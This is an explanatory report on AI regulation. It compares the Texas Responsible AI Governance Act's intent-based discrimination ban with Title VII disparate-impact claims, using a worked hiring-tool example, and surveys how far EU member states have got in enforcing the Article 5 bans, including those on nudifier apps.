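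Those intermediaries may be easier to influence than the sites. Fines for breaching Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but for small companies the cap is again the lower of the two. A nudifier with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which its owners might treat as a business expense, but losing its web host or payment provider could put it out of business.

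### Texas bans the intention

Texas chose a much narrower ban. Its *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, signed in June 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a group that civil rights law protects. Under the Act, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. The Act has no high-risk category and does not single out hiring, housing or lending, as Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws* points out.

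Texas's rule forbids only discrimination that already violates state or federal law, so it creates few new duties for a law-abiding company. Its main effect is to give the attorney general another way to sue. It also applies directly to developers, so the attorney general could sue the secretly biased vendor that the judge imagined in *Mobley v. Workday* without having to show that the vendor was an employer's agent.

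The Act treats sexual deepfakes the same way. It bans developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing unlawful ones. The ban might cover a nudifier site, but it would not cover a general chatbot with poor filters, because the chatbot has other purposes. The EU's second route is meant to cover systems like that chatbot.

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and must first give the company 60 days' notice. If the company cures the violation in that time, documents how it did so and changes its policies where necessary, the attorney general cannot sue. Otherwise, a court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers incurable, and $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

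A company also has a defence if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

- Someone, such as a developer or deployer, tells the company about it.
- The company finds it through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave.
- The company finds it by following a state agency's guidelines.
- The company finds it through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework.

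Following a framework therefore matters only for the last of the four, and even then the company must discover the violation to have a defence. Colorado's 2024 Act had a similar defence but also required the company to fix the problem, which the Texas defence does not mention. Read literally, the Texas defence would protect a company that did nothing after its tests revealed that one of its managers had set out to discriminate, though a court might well reject that reading.

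### One hiring tool under two tests

Suppose a Texas employer uses a tool that deducts points for gaps in employment. The tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women and advances 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.21/0.30 = 0.70. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 times.

To win under the Texas Act, the attorney general would need evidence of what the employer or developer intended. The ratio could support the case but not prove it. A manager's message defending the deduction because "it keeps out the mothers" would be much stronger evidence. Even then, the employer could avoid a lawsuit by removing the deduction within 60 days. The Act does not define a cure, so it is unclear whether the employer would have to reconsider any of the women it had rejected.

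In a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, the women would first have to show that the deduction caused the gap. The employer would then have to prove that the deduction is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeded, the women could still win by showing that the employer had refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Suppose the tool would advance 290 men and 270 women without the deduction, and that they would perform just as well in the job. The ratio would be 0.27/0.29 = 0.93, and the employer would find it hard to defend the original version.

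| Evidence | Texas Act | Disparate impact under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| A ratio of 0.70 and nothing else | Not enough | The employer must justify the deduction |
| A ratio of 0.70, but the deduction predicts performance and no fairer method works as well | Not enough | The employer wins |
| A ratio of 0.70, and the employer refuses a fairer method that works as well | Not enough without other evidence of intent | The women win |
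| A ratio of 0.95, and messages show that managers wanted fewer women | A violation, with 60 days to cure it | This claim probably fails, but one for disparate treatment could succeed |

The Texas Act does not repeal Title VII, so these women could use either the statistics or the messages in a federal lawsuit. They could not sue under the Texas Act. They might not be able to complain under it either, because the attorney general's complaints website is for "consumers", which the Act defines to exclude people acting in an employment context.

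Ackie, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation*, advise employers that the Act places very little of its burden on them. An employer does not have to test its tool, keep selection rates, calculate the ratio between them or explain a rejection. Texas cities cannot impose these requirements themselves because the Act overrides local rules on the use of AI, so Houston, for example, could not copy New York City's audit law.

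The case for the intent rule is that companies know what it forbids. An employer can be sure that it did not set out to exclude women, but it may not know whether a court will accept its justification for a ratio of 0.70. The rule also does not push employers to adjust their results by race or sex to protect themselves. But discrimination often happens without intent, and the Texas ban would not have applied to Amazon's abandoned hiring tool.

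No case under the discrimination rule appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### Who enforces the EU's bans

The three older EU bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities have been able to fine violations since 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to appoint those authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that only nine member states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which supervises certifiers.

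| Position on 17 June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities named | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One named, or proposals announced | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| None named | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Germany has since given the job to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which received more than 40 new posts for it, according to Köver. The Austrian Green party complained in a press release that Austria still had no authority on 2 December (Grüne (2026)). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, opened a central AI office only five months before the new bans began. Ireland has spread enforcement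 across 15 existing bodies, which may not have staff who can test an image generator.

The Commission's AI Office would handle a case like Grok's, but an independent nudifier site would normally fall to a national authority, even if it runs on a large company's model. Mantzarlis found that at least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. The best-resourced regulator is therefore responsible for the companies that are easiest to find, and even its resources are modest. The Commission's AI evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

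No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026. The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they stop nudifier tools from spreading. The Commission, the Irish data protection regulator and two British regulators had already opened investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Those investigations began before the new bans applied, so they must rest on other laws.

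One of the ten nudifier sites, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down. This may be an early success for the ban, but Estonia was among the countries with no authority in June, so the owners may have closed the site to avoid trouble or for an unrelated reason.

### Do bans save work?

A clear ban can make a regulator's job much easier. If a call centre buys software that its vendor advertises for scoring agents' moods, the contract and the brochure may be enough to prove a violation. Under the high-risk rules, the regulator would have to read a technical file, examine the test data and decide whether the remaining errors were acceptable. A ban can also work without any enforcement cases, because a company with a reputation to protect and its own legal department will usually drop a product it cannot lawfully sell.

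A ban saves regulators less work when it contains its own test of safeguards. To act against a general image generator, an authority has to measure how often the filters fail, compare them with competitors' filters and decide whether they are adequate. Texas's rule is easy to state, but the attorney general has to prove that someone intended to discriminate, and a careful wrongdoer will not put that intent in writing.

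Bans can also block useful systems. A call centre that wanted software to detect when an agent is distressed after an abusive call could use it only by showing a medical or safety reason. The loss seems small here, since a supervisor can ask the agent. The overall loss is harder to judge because nobody has data on products that companies decided not to build. The exceptions for bias testing and for police work based on verifiable facts suggest that legislators tried to limit such losses.

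The most persuasive criticism of bans is that companies and regulators will argue about what "solely", "workplace", "adequate" and "intent" mean instead of how much risk to accept. An employer in New York can avoid an audit by giving its tool's score slightly less weight, and a police force could similarly try to avoid a ban by adding a weak fact to a profile.

Even so, a dispute about a definition may be better than one about whether a risk is acceptable. Once a court has decided whether an old arrest is enough to exempt a profile from the ban on crime prediction, every police force in the EU can use the answer. Deciding that one hiring tool's residual risk is acceptable gives little guidance on the next tool. But until someone brings the first cases, each company and police force will rely on its own reading of the exceptions.
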